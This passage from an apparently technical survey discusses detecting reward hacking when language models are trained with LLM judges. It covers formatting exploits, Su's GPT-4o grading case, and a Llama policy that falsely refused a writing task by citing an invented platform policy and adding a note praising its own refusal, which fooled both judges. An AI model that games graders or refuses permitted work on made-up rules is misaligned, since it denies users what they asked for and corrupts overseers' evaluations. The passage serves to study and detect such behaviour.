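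$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A high $G$ means that the score depends more on format than on content.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Changing the format lowered its score by 0.31, while changing the content raised it by 0.12. A clear summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its score fell by 0.08 when the format was changed and by 0.15 when the content was changed. $G$ is about 0.35 for the summary but 1.6 for the repetitive answer, which is outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. The formula is unreliable when one of the losses is negative, so it is safer to look at the two losses separately.

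Akter and colleagues compared their full detector, which combines this test with two others, with human labels on 1,200 instances from four tasks and two judges. Averaged over the eight combinations of task and judge, its precision was about 72% and its recall about 76%. They report 74.2% and 78.6% as the overall figures, but those are from the best combination. Roughly a quarter of the flagged responses did not exploit the judge, and the detector missed about a quarter of the responses that did. It is accurate enough to compare the share of flagged responses at two checkpoints, but not to determine whether any single response exploits the judge.

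The test also depends on the rewrite preserving the meaning. Akter and colleagues required the rewrite to be close to the original by two automatic measures, and people judged 87% of a sample equivalent. When a format change failed these checks, the false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

Rewriting can lower a score for reasons unrelated to training, so a rewriting test needs a control, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) shows. The researchers used GRPO to train a policy on Skywork, a reward model that scores the steps of a mathematical argument. On held-out competition problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641, then fell to 0.472 when they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain, and they attribute this part of the gain to style.

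But a reward model may give any rephrased solution a lower score. If rephrasing also lowered the scores of the starting policy's solutions by 0.05, training would account for only 0.119 of the loss, and style for 30% of the gain. A team should therefore rewrite answers from both checkpoints and subtract the earlier checkpoint's loss from the later one's. It should also have the evaluation judge grade the rewritten answers. If the training judge's score falls and the evaluation judge's stays the same, only the training judge was rewarding the feature.

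The part of the gain that survives rewriting may not be real either. In *Reward Under Attack*, 57% of the reward gain survived rephrasing, yet the policy's accuracy stayed close to zero as the reward rose. The reward model must therefore have rewarded something in the content that didn't help solve the problems.

### Looking for the answer itself

Accuracy is useful here because it doesn't depend on either judge's preferences. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case, found by accident, that a simple program settled. Su was comparing 16 training runs across four models and four reward mixtures, for a project on teaching models when not to answer. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o had the correct answer to each question when it graded a response.

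Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the share of SimpleQA responses that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. SimpleQA is another set of factual questions, and the policy hadn't trained on it. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump.

Su then checked whether the end-of-training responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer or its main words. By that point, GPT-4o's pass rate was well below its peak.

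| Policy | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 8 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 47 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| Trained on a mixture with 45% HotpotQA | 7 of 150 | 15 of 150 |

GPT-4o marked nearly six times as many responses correct as before training, but slightly fewer of them contained the answer. Of the 47 that it marked correct, about 40 didn't. (Su's summary says that only 6.7% of the "correct" responses contained the reference answer. In the table, 6.7% is the share of all 150 responses, and the share among those marked correct is about 15%.)

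Matching words misses correct answers that are phrased differently, and it accepts responses that mention the right answer only to reject it. It can still settle the question here because the change is so large and the same program grades both policies. The new responses could be correct only if the trained policy had started paraphrasing nearly every answer.

Su also ruled out judge noise by having GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. It marked 32% to 34% correct each time, and 95% to 97% of the individual verdicts never changed.

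The policy had begun to write headings, bold text, bullet points and sections called "Key context". To test whether these features mattered, Su had GPT-4o add structure to the untrained policy's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, so the judge does seem to reward formatting. (A model that reformats an answer might also slip in the right one, which a second search for the reference answer would reveal.)

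Su says that reformatting the trained policy's answers helped little because they already had the format that the judge rewards. The results only partly support this. When GPT-5 reformatted the answers, the trained policy's pass rate on SimpleQA fell by 1.3 points, while the untrained policy's rose by 14.7. When GPT-4o did, the trained policy's pass rate rose by 10.0 points, nearly as much as the untrained policy's 12.0. Removing the headings and lists from the trained policy's answers would have been a more direct test.

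Su then switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no more reward hacking in many further runs. But reward hacking had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, and Su didn't repeat that run with the original prompt and other seeds, so it isn't clear how often the original prompt would have led to it.

Most rubric tasks have no reference answer. A team can mix in some prompts that do have one, written in the same style as the rest, and check whether accuracy on them rises along with the training reward. This works only if the policy behaves the same way on both kinds of prompt.

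A program can also check for obvious defects. Yang and colleagues report that late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the maximum length, and the responses were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. An evaluation judge could hardly be wrong to mark these down, so for that run the defects are stronger evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap or the direction of the errors.

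### When the evaluation judge falls for it too

All of these checks begin with a divergence, but sometimes there isn't one because the policy has learned to produce outputs that deceive both judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

The set-up was much like that of Gao and colleagues in 2022. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores and then served as training judges for three policies. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

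With judges that didn't reason, the policies showed the usual divergence. Most eventually received the maximum score from their training judge while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose, and the gold judge also rated the policies very highly by the end. A team comparing the two scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

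Liu and colleagues then read the responses. When asked for 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade writing any text. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, a note saying that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for. They inspected 100 examples and found the same strategy throughout.

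The gold judge still gave high scores after its instructions were rewritten several times to warn it about this pattern. The same policy had the 89.6% win rate in creative writing mentioned earlier, on Arena-Hard-V2, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. The policy won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, so the trick worked less well there. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts.

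Agreement with the gold judge, measured before training, did not predict exploitation of the training judge. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, given rubrics written by the gold judge, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 with the gold judge, compared with 0.86 for the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. The gold judge's scores revealed the exploitation by policies trained with the non-reasoning judge, but policies trained with the reasoning judge fooled the gold judge.

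The difference probably arose because the reasoning judges had first trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained reasoning judges only to predict the scores, the policies diverged from the gold judge in the usual way. A training judge that imitates the evaluation judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, and a policy that learns to exploit one judge can then exploit the other. This is a bigger problem than the correlated errors found in panels of judges, because here training led the policy to a weakness the judges shared. For the same reason, a team shouldn't use the evaluation judge to produce training data for the training judge.

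One warning sign was that the gold judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, much as Su's pass rate did after step 400. A sudden improvement in both scores is a good reason to read some responses. This doesn't take long if the exploit is common. If it appears in a tenth of responses, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example.

### The same three models without the rubric

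A policy can also score well with two judges that apply the rubric correctly, because the rubric itself leaves something out. The medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B showed no problem on most of the measures in this section. Its training reward and the panel's score stayed close, its exploitation rate didn't rise, and its HealthBench score went up and stayed up.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare this policy's final answers with the untrained policy's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. Since the models were the same, the reversal must come from what they were asked to assess. The rubric-free comparison also asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

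| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became nearly three times as long. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward a policy for adding more and more material, so a better training judge reduced the problem but can't fix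 it. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B as with GPT-4o-mini.

The rubric-free verdict isn't neutral, however. The models were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score an answer that lists many items with several mistakes below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The two policies differ in much this way, so different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained policy. The result was much less lopsided on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

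So the rubric, the physicians' criteria in HealthBench and the rubric-free comparison lead to different conclusions about whether training helped this policy. Reducing judge noise or adding prompts wouldn't resolve the difference. Doctors could compare the two policies' answers blind, but someone would first have to decide how to weigh completeness against mistakes.
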